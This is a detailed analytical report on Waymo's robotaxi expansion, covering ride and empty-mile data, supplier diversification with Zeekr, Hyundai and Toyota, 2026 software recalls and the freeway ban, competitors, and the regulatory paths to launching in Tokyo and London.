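Waymo provided 250,000 paid rides a week in May 2025. *Waymo Secures $16 Billion to Expand Robotaxi Operations Worldwide*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports about 400,000 a week in February 2026. By August there were about 500,000. In October, Stumpf still put the number at more than 500,000, so Waymo was only about halfway to its goal of one million a week.

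Weekly rides have grown steadily, by around 17,000 each month. At that pace, Waymo would reach one million weekly rides in early 2029. A larger fleet could get it there much sooner. At the August average of 18 rides per car per day, 8,000 cars would provide about one million rides a week, and 20,000 would provide about 2.5 million.

But that average has been falling. In May 2025 Waymo's 1,500 cars each made about 24 paid rides a day. The fleet is now more than two and a half times as large, but the number of rides has only doubled. Some decline is normal for a company that keeps expanding into new cities, where cars have to be available before many people use them. The decline could also mean that Waymo is adding cars faster than it finds passengers.

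In his September article, Herger gave a higher estimate of Waymo's rides, suggesting about 4 million a month across the country. Half a million a week is only about 2.2 million a month. Herger started from 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco area alone, which can't be right, because all of California had only 1.53 million in September, its busiest month so far. The 1.4 million was probably the figure for the entire state.

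#### Empty miles in California

The most detailed evidence on demand comes from the ride and mileage figures that Waymo has to report to the California Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard analysed the figures for the third quarter of 2026.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | About 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | About 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Average ride | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |
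| Share of miles with no rider on board | 41.1% | 47.9% |

Waymo provided a record of about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than in September 2025. July and August averaged only around 288,000 a week, so the quarter as a whole was 3% below the one before. September's weekly average was about 8% above the previous peak in April. Waymo was still growing in California, but slowly for a company that wants five times as many cars.

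Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles over the same quarter, and more than four-fifths of the additional miles were empty. A robotaxi drives empty on the way to a pickup and when it has no ride assigned, for example when it goes to charge or moves to a busier district. Driving with no ride assigned increased by 50% in a single quarter. The share of miles with a passenger had risen from 45% to about 58% in earlier quarters, but Waymo has now lost roughly half of that improvement.

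Hubbard offers three possible explanations, which could all be true at once. Waymo may have added cars faster than demand grew, it may have been preparing to serve new areas, or the freeway pause may have left its cars badly distributed. Having too many cars would be a reason to slow the plan down. Driving to prepare for new areas is an investment, and the effects of the pause should fade by themselves.

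The California figures don't show which of these mattered most. The shares of empty miles cover the whole quarter, so they combine two poor months with a record one. The commission also withholds the number of trips in each neighbourhood, so it's impossible to tell whether the empty cars were in the new areas or the old ones. Waiting times would help. If people got a car within a minute or two, there were probably too many cars, whereas long waits despite the empty cars would suggest the cars were in the wrong places.

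The figures suggest that a shortage of cars was not holding Waymo back in California that summer. Cars drove 16 million miles without a passenger that quarter, and hundreds of finished vans were parked in Arizona, so more deliveries would not have produced many more rides. This may have changed by the fourth quarter, since September's increase came just as Waymo received permission to serve more of the state.

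#### Where 16,000 more cars could go

In September, Waymo gave 357,000 rides a week in California, about 70% of its national total of half a million, with little more than half of its cars. That is around 24 rides per car per day in California and perhaps 13 elsewhere. The second number is rough because Waymo rounds its national total and California's count may include some free rides, but rounding alone can't explain the gap.

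Much of the growth would have to happen outside California, in places where Waymo's cars are less busy. Even if Waymo had as many robotaxis in each of its 15 American cities as it has in the San Francisco area, it would have only about 18,000. Nashville, which had more than 100 in September, would need about twelve times as many to match the San Francisco area. New cities can take some of the remaining cars, and Herger writes that Waymo is preparing to enter another dozen in the United States.

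If 20,000 cars averaged only 13 rides a day each, Waymo would have to sell 1.8 million rides a week. That is more than three and a half times as many as in the autumn of 2026, and weekly rides last took fifteen months to double. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that tens of thousands of people signed up before the service opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. This shows curiosity, but signing up is free, and a person who tries a robotaxi once adds little to weekly demand.

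## What does Waymo gain and lose by buying from several carmakers?

Waymo lost its sole supplier when Jaguar stopped making the I-PACE for its own reasons, and Waymo kept growing only because it had stockpiled the cars. With Zeekr, Hyundai and Toyota all supplying it, one carmaker's decision should do less damage. But each model Waymo adds brings extra costs, and having several suppliers protects only its supply of cars. Its most serious interruptions in 2026 came from its own software, which all of its cars share.

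### Protection against losing a supplier

The three newer suppliers face different risks. Congress could shut out the Ojai because its maker, Zeekr, is Chinese. Hyundai builds the Ioniq 5 in Georgia, so that would not affect it, but Hyundai could use the factory for hybrids if they sell better. The bZ4X will come from Japan and go first to customers there, so it doesn't depend on American policy towards China or American demand for electric cars.

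Berger, Gerstenfeld and Zeng (2004), in *How many suppliers are best?*, offer a simple way to think about the value of this. They separate events that stop a single supplier from events that stop all of them at once. If U is the chance that any one supplier fails by itself, S is the chance of a shared event and n is the number of suppliers, the chance of losing them all is:

S + (1 − S) × Uⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 2% and U is 10%. A company with one supplier then has an 11.8% chance of being left with no supplier. A second supplier reduces that to about 3%, and a third only to 2.1%, because the shared events remain. On this reasoning, Hyundai adds far more security to Waymo's American fleet than a third carmaker would. The formula somewhat understates the value of a third carmaker because it covers only a complete loss of supply, and Waymo would also suffer if one of two carmakers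 stopped and the other couldn't raise its output.

Waymo can also protect itself by keeping a stock of cars, as it did with the I-PACE and may be doing with the Ojai. In *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies for Managing Supply Chain Disruption Risks*, Tomlin (2006) compared holding stock with using a second supplier, using a mathematical model of a company that can buy from a cheap, unreliable supplier and a more expensive, reliable one. Stock works best against short, frequent interruptions, while a second supplier becomes more attractive when interruptions are rare and long. An import ban on the Ojai would be a rare, long interruption and could well be permanent, while a stock of a few thousand vans would cover Waymo's needs for only some months.

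A supply failure can hurt a company well beyond the missing parts. Hendricks and Singhal (2005) studied 827 announcements of supply problems by listed American companies between 1989 and 2000. They compared each company's shares with those of similar companies over three years, starting a year before the announcement, and found returns nearly 40% lower on average. Part of the gap opened before the announcement, so some of these companies were probably in trouble already, and the study doesn't show that supply problems caused the whole loss.

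Having several suppliers should also help Waymo negotiate, though less than it would help a company buying tyres or screws, because Waymo can only threaten to move an order to a car it has already adapted and approved. Hyundai's first commercial deliveries came about two years after it and Waymo announced their partnership, so a carmaker that wants to raise its price knows roughly how long Waymo would need to bring in a replacement. Dividing the orders also makes Waymo a smaller customer of each carmaker, and Jaguar's case shows that a small customer can do little to keep a model in production.

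Even if nothing goes wrong, buying from several carmakers gives Waymo a choice of vehicles. The Ojai works well at busy kerbs and for passengers who have trouble getting into a car. The bZ4X is an ordinary crossover, but Toyota already sells and services it in countries where people drive on the left.

### What each extra model costs

Waymo must repeat much of the work of adapting the Waymo Driver for each new car model, including the sensor layout, the braking measurements and the safety review. Regulators can cause further delay, as California's did before letting Waymo charge for rides in the Ojai.

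Running several models continues to add costs after launch. Each depot needs bumpers, doors, windscreens and suspension parts for every model it looks after, and mechanics and roadside crews have to learn each car. Waymo can limit this by giving a city only one or two models, but then it loses some flexibility because it can't easily move cars to cities that need more. When Waymo retired the Chrysler Pacifica in 2023, one of its reasons was that a single model would be easier to support.

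Airlines face a similar choice. Southwest Airlines flies only the Boeing 737, so it needs only one pool of pilots, one set of simulators and one main stock of parts. In March 2019 regulators grounded the newest version, the 737 MAX, after two crashes in which flight-control software pushed the nose down. Southwest had 34 of them in a fleet of about 750 and was waiting for dozens more. It estimated that the groundings cut its 2019 operating income by $828 million. An airline that also had Airbus planes on order would have kept receiving those.

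The comparison with airlines is less exact because pilots need separate training for each aircraft type, which is a large part of what a second type costs an airline. Waymo has no drivers to retrain, so its costs come more from testing and approving each model before it carries passengers. It pays most of these costs once per model, however many cars it buys.

#### A worked example

Suppose Waymo plans to buy all its cars from one carmaker over several years and is considering a second. The numbers in this example are assumptions, except for Waymo's average of 18 paid rides per car per day in August 2026.

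- Adapting and approving a second model costs $100 million, however many cars Waymo buys.
- There is a 25% chance that the first carmaker stops halfway through. Without a second supplier, half of the planned cars then arrive two years late.
- Each ride earns $5 after running costs, so a car that arrives two years late costs Waymo about $66,000.

| | 2,000 cars | 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of adapting a second model | $100 million | $100 million |
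| The same cost per car in the whole fleet | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss with only one supplier | About $16 million | About $164 million |
| Expected loss per car | About $8,200 | About $8,200 |

For 2,000 cars, a second supplier costs six times as much as the loss it might prevent. It breaks even at around 12,000 cars and is worth having for 20,000. But this calculation assumes that the second carmaker can replace every missing car. If it could replace only half of them, it would save Waymo about $82 million for 20,000 cars, which is less than the second supplier would cost.

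A second American supplier therefore begins to make sense at about 20,000 vehicles, which is Waymo's goal. The Toyota is harder to justify as insurance. Waymo plans for around 100 cars in Tokyo, so a $100 million adaptation would come to $1 million per car. The adaptation may cost much less than that, or Toyota may be paying for part of it. Otherwise, the companies must expect to build far more than 100 cars.

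### Faults that reach every car

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into planned roadworks on a freeway. Waymo recorded five more such events there on 19 April and restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo imposed new restrictions the next day.

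According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Neither cause is related to who built the car. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The new software recognises roadworks better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may have entered them. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The return must have been gradual, since the pause lasted until late July in some places.

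The recall covered 3,871 driving systems, all of the fifth generation. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* concluded that the Ojai should not be affected, because it uses the sixth. But the recall included only systems capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. The sixth-generation system may have the same defect and may have been excluded only because Waymo was not yet using the Ojai that way.

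A recall from the previous month followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA lists 3,791 affected systems from both generations. The sensors had worked but the software made the wrong decision, so the Ojai's better cameras were no protection. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, while it worked on a permanent fix.

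The freeway problem came back in the autumn. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

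California's order applied only in that state, but Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the system can reliably deal with roadworks and emergency vehicles, and has set no date for a decision. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo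 had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

| Recall in 2026 | Vehicles or systems | Generations | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth | May slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road |
| June | 3,871 | Fifth | May enter freeway roadworks and drive at speed |
| November | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth | May enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it |
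| November | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth | May not respond properly to hand signals at a junction |

Rivers treats 4,488 as Waymo's whole fleet. If that is right, Waymo had a little more than half of the 8,000 vehicles it reportedly wanted by the end of the year.

Shared software lets Waymo fix a problem across all its models with one update, so a new Hyundai or Toyota would receive the same correction as an old Jaguar. In June, Waymo updated every car capable of driverless operation in two weeks. But the November incidents show that the June update had not solved the freeway problem. NHTSA has also opened an inquiry into whether an earlier update worked. It was meant to make Waymo's cars wait for school buses that have their red lights flashing, but the cars committed most of the violations with the update already installed.

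Some of the hardware creates a similar risk. A shortage of one of Waymo's custom chips would hold up every model that uses it. The Ojai gets its sensors and computers in Mesa, and the Ioniq 5 probably does too, so a fire there could stop two carmakers' vehicles from reaching passengers. Toyota plans to install the equipment at Takaoka, which would give Waymo a second place to do this work. That might protect its supply more than adding another model of car would.

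### How Tesla, Zoox and Uber do it

Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020 for $1.2 billion, designs and builds its own robotaxi, with no steering wheel or pedals. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) explains that a company that designs the whole vehicle can build layers of safety into the car, the software and fleet operations together. Such a company also doesn't have to work around a cabin meant for a driver or wait for a carmaker to alter a production model. Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder, believes Amazon would not have bought the company without the vehicle.

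Levinson expects Zoox to spend "double-digit billions" to scale up its technology (Axios, 2026, *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas*). Its car, which has no steering wheel, also needs an exemption from federal safety standards. NHTSA granted one in July 2026 that covers eight standards, including those for brakes and windscreen defrosting, but it lasts only two years and is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*). Zoox eventually wants to build four times that many, 10,000 a year, at its California plant (Claims Journal, 2025, *Amazon's Zoox Driverless Car Gets Clearance From Regulator*). Waymo avoids this limit because it buys certified cars that keep their steering wheels.

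Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August and plans to offer public rides in Miami and Austin next. In March it expected to have about 100 robotaxis, a small fraction of Waymo's fleet, on the road after expanding its service in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

Tesla makes both the driving system and the car, and its main argument is cost. In November it opened invitation-only orders for its two-seat Cybercab at $29,990, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Morgan Stanley estimates that a finished Ojai costs about four times as much. The comparison slightly favors Tesla, because the Ojai has twice as many seats and the Cybercab's price may not cover the cost of making it. Even so, Waymo would struggle to get close to Tesla's cost while it has to buy vehicles from a carmaker, pay tariffs on some of them and have the sensors fitted at a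 separate plant.

The Cybercab has carried paying passengers in Austin since 3 September, and Tesla planned to start a Cybercab service in Dallas in November. Potter reports in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that, as of late October, every Cybercab Tesla built was going into its own robotaxi fleet. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on 3 December that staff still move stuck cars remotely, and that the software for private owners to do this is unfinished.

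Tesla still faces shortages even though it makes almost everything itself. In October it said battery supply was limiting its car production, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Reports Four-Year High in Passenger-Vehicle Backlog; Cites Battery Limits* (2026). It isn't clear how much this affects the Cybercab. If Cybercab production is limited, Tesla can't turn to another carmaker for a substitute.

Uber spreads its risk more widely than Waymo. It has no driving system of its own and offers other companies' robotaxis in its app. It began offering rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and has since added Motional in Las Vegas, where it also agreed to offer Zoox. In July 2025 it announced a plan with the carmaker Lucid and the software developer Nuro for at least 20,000 robotaxis over six years. If a regulator bans one driving system from freeways, Uber can send a car that uses a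 different one, and if every robotaxi has to stop, it still has human drivers. Buying from several carmakers doesn't give Waymo this protection, because all its cars use its own driving system.

But Uber has to share the fare with its partners, who can also sell rides through their own apps, as Waymo does in most of its cities. Waymo also has by far the largest fleet of Uber's American robotaxi partners, so a long interruption to its service would leave Uber with few other driverless cars to send.

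Waymo is much larger than Zoox, but its success so far is weak evidence for buying from several carmakers, because it built nearly all of its present service with one model, the I-PACE. The evidence favours buying cars over designing them, at least for a company that wants thousands of vehicles early. That conclusion could change if Tesla can make Cybercabs cheaply in large numbers and run them without staff intervening.

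### What the carmakers get out of it

A fleet customer helps to fill Hyundai's factory in Georgia and is also more predictable than private buyers, according to the article on JRJ, although that predictability depends on whether Waymo and other developers expand on schedule. Popa reports that José Muñoz, Hyundai's chief executive, has said building robotaxis is becoming "a business unit on itself".

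Other carmakers have come to the same conclusion. Rivian, Lucid and Stellantis have all announced agreements to supply Uber or other robotaxi companies. Stellantis did so even though Waymo had taken few of the planned Chrysler minivans. More interest from carmakers gives Waymo more potential suppliers, but it also lets Waymo's rivals buy suitable cars without spending years designing their own.

Carmakers learn from the work too. A company that has put backup steering, backup brakes and automatic doors into a production model can offer them to other developers. At Takaoka, Toyota's engineers will see up close how Waymo's equipment fits together and what goes wrong with it. Toyota has worked with several other robotaxi developers, and Hyundai owns one, Motional. Waymo therefore has to protect its designs from companies whose help it needs to build its cars. It can keep its driving software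 to itself, and the software is much harder to copy than the equipment.

Carmakers that know what became of the Chrysler and Jaguar plans may also insist on a minimum order before changing a production line. If Zeekr, Hyundai and Toyota all did so, Waymo would have to keep buying cars from each of them even during a freeway ban or a fall in demand. Buying from several carmakers to avoid a shortage could then leave Waymo paying for more cars than it needs.

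## Why does the Toyota start in Japan?

Waymo was already preparing a taxi service in Tokyo when it and Toyota named Japan as the bZ4X's first market. It had test cars in the city, a taxi company to look after them and an app for ordering them. Toyota builds the car in Japan, with the steering wheel on the right. But the companies have not explained why they are starting there, or confirmed that the bZ4X will join the Tokyo service.

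### Waymo in Tokyo since 2025

Waymo announced its Tokyo plans in December 2024 with Nihon Kotsu, Japan's largest taxi company, and GO, which runs a taxi app. The two partners are closely connected, since Ichiro Kawanabe is GO's chairman and a director of Nihon Kotsu.

In April 2025, Nihon Kotsu's drivers began driving Waymo's cars manually on Tokyo's public roads to collect data for Waymo's software. Washington Examiner's *Toyota launches partnership with Waymo over self-driving taxis* lists the seven wards they mapped, which cover most of the city's centre: Minato, Shinjuku, Shibuya, Chiyoda, Chūō, Shinagawa and Kōtō. Waymo had not previously tested its cars in traffic that keeps to the left.

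By late March 2026 the cars were driving themselves, with a Nihon Kotsu driver behind the wheel. The driver was still there in mid-September, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. Waymo has not announced any trips in Tokyo without a specialist on board, and the public cannot yet ride. The cars were test vehicles that nobody could book in January, when Malay Mail (2026), summarising an article in The Japan Times, wrote that Japan had "quietly welcomed its first robotaxis".

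The Tokyo launch may be later than Waymo once hoped. At the press event in March, Panigrahi indicated that it could happen in a few months, which Road to Autonomy took to mean July or August. In September the three companies said they aimed to launch in 2027 if regulators approve and the remaining tests go well.

Waymo, Nihon Kotsu and GO plan to start with a small fleet, expand it to around 100 cars and run it day and night. Customers will be able to order a car in either GO's app or Waymo's. Fares will stay at their present level, according to *自動運転タクシーが2027年いよいよ東京を走る｢Waymo｣日本交通､GOが描く商用化への道* (石井, 2026), an article in the business magazine Toyo Keizai. According to 环球网's *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (2026), Waymo will supply the driving system and fleet-management software, Nihon Kotsu will handle daily operations, depots and customer support, and GO will design the service and deal with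 local taxi companies.

### The permissions a driverless taxi needs

Waymo needs no special permit to test in Japan with a driver at the wheel, as long as its cars meet the ordinary safety rules. To carry paying passengers without a driver, it and its partners need permission under three laws.

Since 2020, Japan's Road Transport Vehicle Act has treated an automated driving system as safety equipment, like the brakes, that must meet national standards. The transport ministry examines the system and sets the conditions in which it may drive, such as the roads, speeds and weather. A Level 4 system must be able to stop the car safely by itself if it develops a fault or those conditions are no longer met.

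A new model has to pass this examination even if it uses a driving system the ministry already knows, so approval of the I-PACE would not cover the bZ4X. The standard bZ4X already has Japanese type approval, which certifies that a model meets the country's technical rules, but this approval doesn't cover Waymo's equipment or the changes Toyota makes for it.

The operator then needs a permit to run the car without a driver, which the Road Traffic Act has allowed since April 2023. Each prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, decides whether to grant it. The operator submits a plan that sets out the vehicles, the area, the hours, the staff and what they will do after an accident. The commission must consult the local mayors and consider whether the cars would seriously obstruct other traffic and whether the service would benefit residents. A trained supervisor must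 ride in the car or monitor it remotely. Because the plan identifies the vehicles, the operator would need the commission's permission to add a Toyota to a service approved for Jaguars. That should be easier than a first application if the area and the staff stay the same.

The last requirement is a taxi licence. According to the trade publication Just Auto, only licensed taxi companies may operate passenger services of this kind, which is why Waymo needs a partner such as Nihon Kotsu. The licence belongs to the company, so a new model doesn't require another one, although each car must still be registered as a taxi. The licence covers only a defined area. If Waymo and Toyota started near the Takaoka plant instead of in Tokyo, they would need a company licensed there and a permit from a different commission.

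Eiheiji, a small town on Japan's Sea of Japan side, was the first to complete the process for a Level 4 service. The ministry approved its small electric carts in March 2023, the prefecture's commission issued the permit in May, and the carts began carrying passengers later that month. They travelled at up to 12 km/h along about 2 km of a former railway line. The operator still had to suspend the service for several months after a cart touched a parked bicycle. Waymo is asking for permission to drive at ordinary speeds on some of the busiest streets in the world, so Eiheiji's timetable is a poor guide to how long the process will take in Tokyo.

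In September Waymo was still working with ministries to get its permits and licences. If it opens with the I-PACE, it can seek the Toyota's approval separately, so a delay to one car need not hold up the other. If it waits for the Toyota, it can't carry passengers until it has finished testing the new car and had it approved.

### Reasons for choosing Japan and a Toyota

The companies' stated reasons are broad and don't explain why the bZ4X should start in Japan, so any more specific reasons are inferences. In the Japanese release, Toyota and Waymo say they want to reduce accidents caused by human error and make travel easier for more people. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, says Waymo chose Toyota because it respects the safety, reliability and quality of Toyota's cars. For the Tokyo service, Waymo and its taxi partners cite Japan's ageing population and a coming shortage of workers.

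Production at home is probably the most important reason. If an early car has a loose connector or a badly placed sensor, Toyota's engineers can examine it within a day or so and correct the work at Takaoka before many more cars leave the plant. News On Japan describes the plant as a base for supplying robotaxis to other countries, and it makes sense to fix such problems before exporting. Avoiding tariffs is not a reason, because Japan charges none on imported cars, including the Ojai.

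Japan is also a convenient place to start because it drives on the left, as does the United Kingdom, which comes next. Jiji Press (2026) mentions this similarity in *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan*. Having the steering wheel on the right matters mainly during tests, when the specialist behind it needs a clear view to turn or overtake. Toyota isn't the only carmaker that can meet this need, since Hyundai already sells a right-hand-drive Ioniq 5 in Japan.

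The Japanese government's support helps any company that wants to run driverless cars. The government aims to have automated vehicles operating in more than 100 places by 2027, according to Automotive World's *TIER IV and Newmo partner on made-in-Japan robotaxi service*. In 2024 it also set out to shorten reviews for Level 4 services from about eleven months to two. Mai Niizoe, a researcher in Tokyo quoted by Malay Mail, thought the government probably wanted to see the country's first robotaxis by 2027.

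Road to Autonomy suggests that Toyota's standing at home could help Waymo with regulators and the public. Toyota knows the ministry's procedures well, but in 2024 the ministry ordered it to reform its certification work after finding irregularities in tests of several models. Toyota also recalled the bZ4X soon after its 2022 launch because the wheels could come loose. Japanese passengers may still trust a Toyota more than an unfamiliar Jaguar or a Chinese van, but they may not trust it without a driver.

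Toyota's dealers could supply parts and carry out repairs almost anywhere in Japan. That would help Waymo if it expanded to smaller cities, but it matters little for 100 cars in central Tokyo, where Nihon Kotsu will maintain the fleet at its own depots. Even in Tokyo, it should be easier to get parts for a Toyota than for the discontinued I-PACE.

Japan has a shortage of taxi drivers. The number employed by taxi companies fell by about a fifth between 2019 and 2023, and many who remain are close to retirement. The shortage gives taxi companies and the government a reason to welcome robotaxis, whoever makes them. It is a weaker explanation for starting in central Tokyo, because taxis are generally much harder to get in the countryside.

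Toyota has its own reasons to want the project in Japan. Jiji Press reports that Toyota plans to start building a self-driving system that uses its own AI into passenger cars in 2028. While it develops that system, working with Waymo lets it see how an established robotaxi service uses and wears out Toyota's cars. The plan may also explain why the two companies have promised so little about putting Waymo's technology into privately owned Toyotas.

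### How much of a Japanese first would it be?

Toyota and Waymo claim only that their service will be the first in Japan to use mass-produced cars made in the country. Jiji Press leaves out that condition and reports that Toyota will launch "the first driverless taxis in Japan", but the first driverless taxis there may well be Jaguars.

Waymo could claim that its Tokyo service is Japan's first driverless service that works like an ordinary taxi. Customers will be able to order a car to take them where they choose within its area, whereas Eiheiji's carts followed a fixed route. 石井 calls the Tokyo service the first attempt in Japan to commercialise Level 4 driving, but passengers paid to ride in the Eiheiji carts in 2023.

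Nissan is the most obvious rival for the narrower claim about Japanese cars. In March 2026 it agreed with Uber and the British developer Wayve to run a pilot in Tokyo with its electric Leaf, which it builds in Japan. Wayve had been testing its system there since early 2025, according to The Next Web's *Uber, Wayve, and Nissan are bringing robotaxis to Tokyo*. The taxi company Hinomaru Kotsu will operate the cars, and Uber will offer the rides in its app. In early September the pilot was still due to start by the end of the year (News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year*).

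These cars could carry the public before Waymo's do, but Hinomaru Kotsu's drivers will sit behind the wheel at first, so the pilot won't count as fully autonomous. If Wayve gets permission to remove the drivers before Waymo puts the bZ4X into driverless service, Nissan will have reached that milestone before Toyota. Columbia Gorge News explains that Wayve's system doesn't rely on maps made in advance, which could help it expand to new districts faster once it is safe enough to drive alone.

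In Osaka, the start-up newmo and its taxi company Yumeshima Kotsu have an agreement with the city to develop automated taxis. PR Times' *Osaka City, newmo, and Yumeshima Kotsu Sign Partnership Agreement* (2026) gave May 2026 as the start of trials on Maishima, an artificial island. Newmo also has a partnership with Tier IV, a Japanese company that develops open-source driving software. The two promote their planned service as "made in Japan", a label that fits it better than it would fit Toyota and Waymo's because the driving system is also Japanese.

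Tier IV had also tested its software in Tokyo in 2020, together with the company now called GO, using Toyota's JPN Taxi, a mass-produced cab made in Japan. Since self-driving systems have already been put in Japanese production cars, the achievement would be to run such cars as a public service with nobody at the wheel, which is difficult even for large companies. Honda planned to launch driverless taxis in Tokyo in 2026 with Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, but its American partners withdrew in 2024. Malay Mail describes the tests by Nissan in Yokohama and by Monet Technologies, a joint venture of SoftBank and Toyota, in Tokyo's Toyosu district as small pilots.

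### Doubts about safety and jobs

Niizoe told The Japan Times that the main challenge is building a system that can handle complex city traffic as well as quiet or rural roads. Waymo says its cars have spent more than a year learning Tokyo's streets and can deal with narrow roads and dense crowds. It also cites its American record. In September it said it was over 15 times safer than human drivers, and in October Dolgov said it was up to 20 times safer, for injuries from serious collisions.

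These figures are encouraging, but they come from American roads, most of which are wider and have fewer cyclists and pedestrians than a side street in Shibuya. In its March and September posts about Tokyo, Waymo didn't report how often a Nihon Kotsu driver had to take over, which would be better evidence of how well the software has adapted.

The November 2026 recall over hand signals is a particular concern in Japan, where drivers regularly meet people directing traffic. Contractors usually post guards with light batons at roadworks. Waymo will have to show that its updated software also responds correctly to these guards, whose gestures and uniforms differ from those of American police.

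Taxi drivers have reason to worry about their jobs. Yasuharu Wakabayashi, Nihon Kotsu's president, says the robotaxis will coexist with human-driven taxis and help make up for future driver shortages. Hinomaru Kotsu's president makes a similar case for the Uber pilot. They are probably right for the first few years, since Tokyo has tens of thousands of taxis and Waymo plans for about 100 cars. But the argument depends on the fleet growing no faster than drivers retire, and neither Waymo nor Nihon Kotsu has promised to limit it.

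Japanese taxi companies have less to fear from robotaxis than their drivers do, because the law requires any robotaxi service to include a taxi company. Waymo therefore has to share the business with at least one of them, whereas in the United States it can compete with taxi companies directly. This protects Nihon Kotsu and Hinomaru Kotsu better than the many smaller companies that have no robotaxi partner and could lose customers to those that do.

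## What must happen before the bZ4X carries passengers in the United Kingdom?

Before a bZ4X can carry passengers in the United Kingdom, national agencies must approve the car and its driving system, and the local taxi regulator must agree to the service. In London, the regulator is Transport for London (TfL), which answers to the Mayor. Waymo is seeking these approvals there with the Jaguar I-PACE, but as of early November 2026 no company had obtained them all. The bZ4X should arrive in 2028 at the earliest, since its makers plan to send it abroad after 2027.

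### Waymo in London so far

Waymo (2025) announced in October 2025 that it intended to offer rides in London in 2026 with nobody behind the wheel, and named Moove as its partner for running the fleet. It added dates in January 2026. Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026) reported a pilot in April and a public service from as soon as September, while The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis* gave the fourth quarter for the launch.

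Waymo's cars began driving themselves in London in April, with trained specialists behind the wheel (Waymo, 2026). The specialists had already driven tens of thousands of miles there by hand, which helped Waymo build a simulated London for its software. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator had permission to sell driverless rides in London as of mid-September.

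At the end of November, Waymo was telling Londoners that it did not yet offer commercial rides. It tests around the clock and lists 19 boroughs and the City of London as test areas. In June the London Assembly (2026), the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, put the test fleet at 100 vehicles, as many as Waymo plans to use in Tokyo. The London cars are left-hand-drive I-PACEs that Waymo originally equipped for its American service.

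Waymo has said it will use the government's new permit scheme for driverless passenger services, but it isn't publicly known whether it has applied. In early November, the agency that runs the scheme would not confirm that it held an application from Waymo, according to FutureSearch's *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride* (2026), a machine-written forecast that gathers news reports. The forecast also states that Transport for London had received no requests for consent by 21 October.

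Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, found that infighting at TfL, a power struggle at City Hall and the limits of the technology all contributed to the delay. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was to blame because it has not published guidelines on what it expects from driverless services. TfL's director of strategy, Christina Calderato, said in July that she did "not think we are in a rush" to publish them.

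The lack of guidelines makes it harder for Waymo to design a service that TfL will accept. But it can't be the reason no car had passed the national technical assessment by the autumn, because TfL doesn't carry out that assessment.

### What the law requires

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the main British law on driverless cars, and the government plans to have all of it in force in the second half of 2027. It brought forward Part 5, which covers permits for passenger services, so that small pilots could start sooner. Part 5 took effect on 15 May 2026, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Until the rest of the Act is in force, the transport secretary decides which cars can safely drive themselves and lists them under the older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.

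A permit replaces the licence for a taxi or a private hire vehicle, the British term for a car that passengers book in advance, such as an Uber. TfL issues those licences in London, but the national Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) handles the new permits. TfL still has a veto, because under section 85 of the Act the government cannot grant a permit for a taxi-like service without the consent of every licensing authority in whose area the service may operate.

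The official guide for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), explains how the veto works. TfL has six weeks to answer once the DVSA asks for its consent. If TfL doesn't answer, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. A refusal with written reasons ends the application. The Act gives the company no specific right of appeal, but the company can dispute the decision through TfL's procedures.

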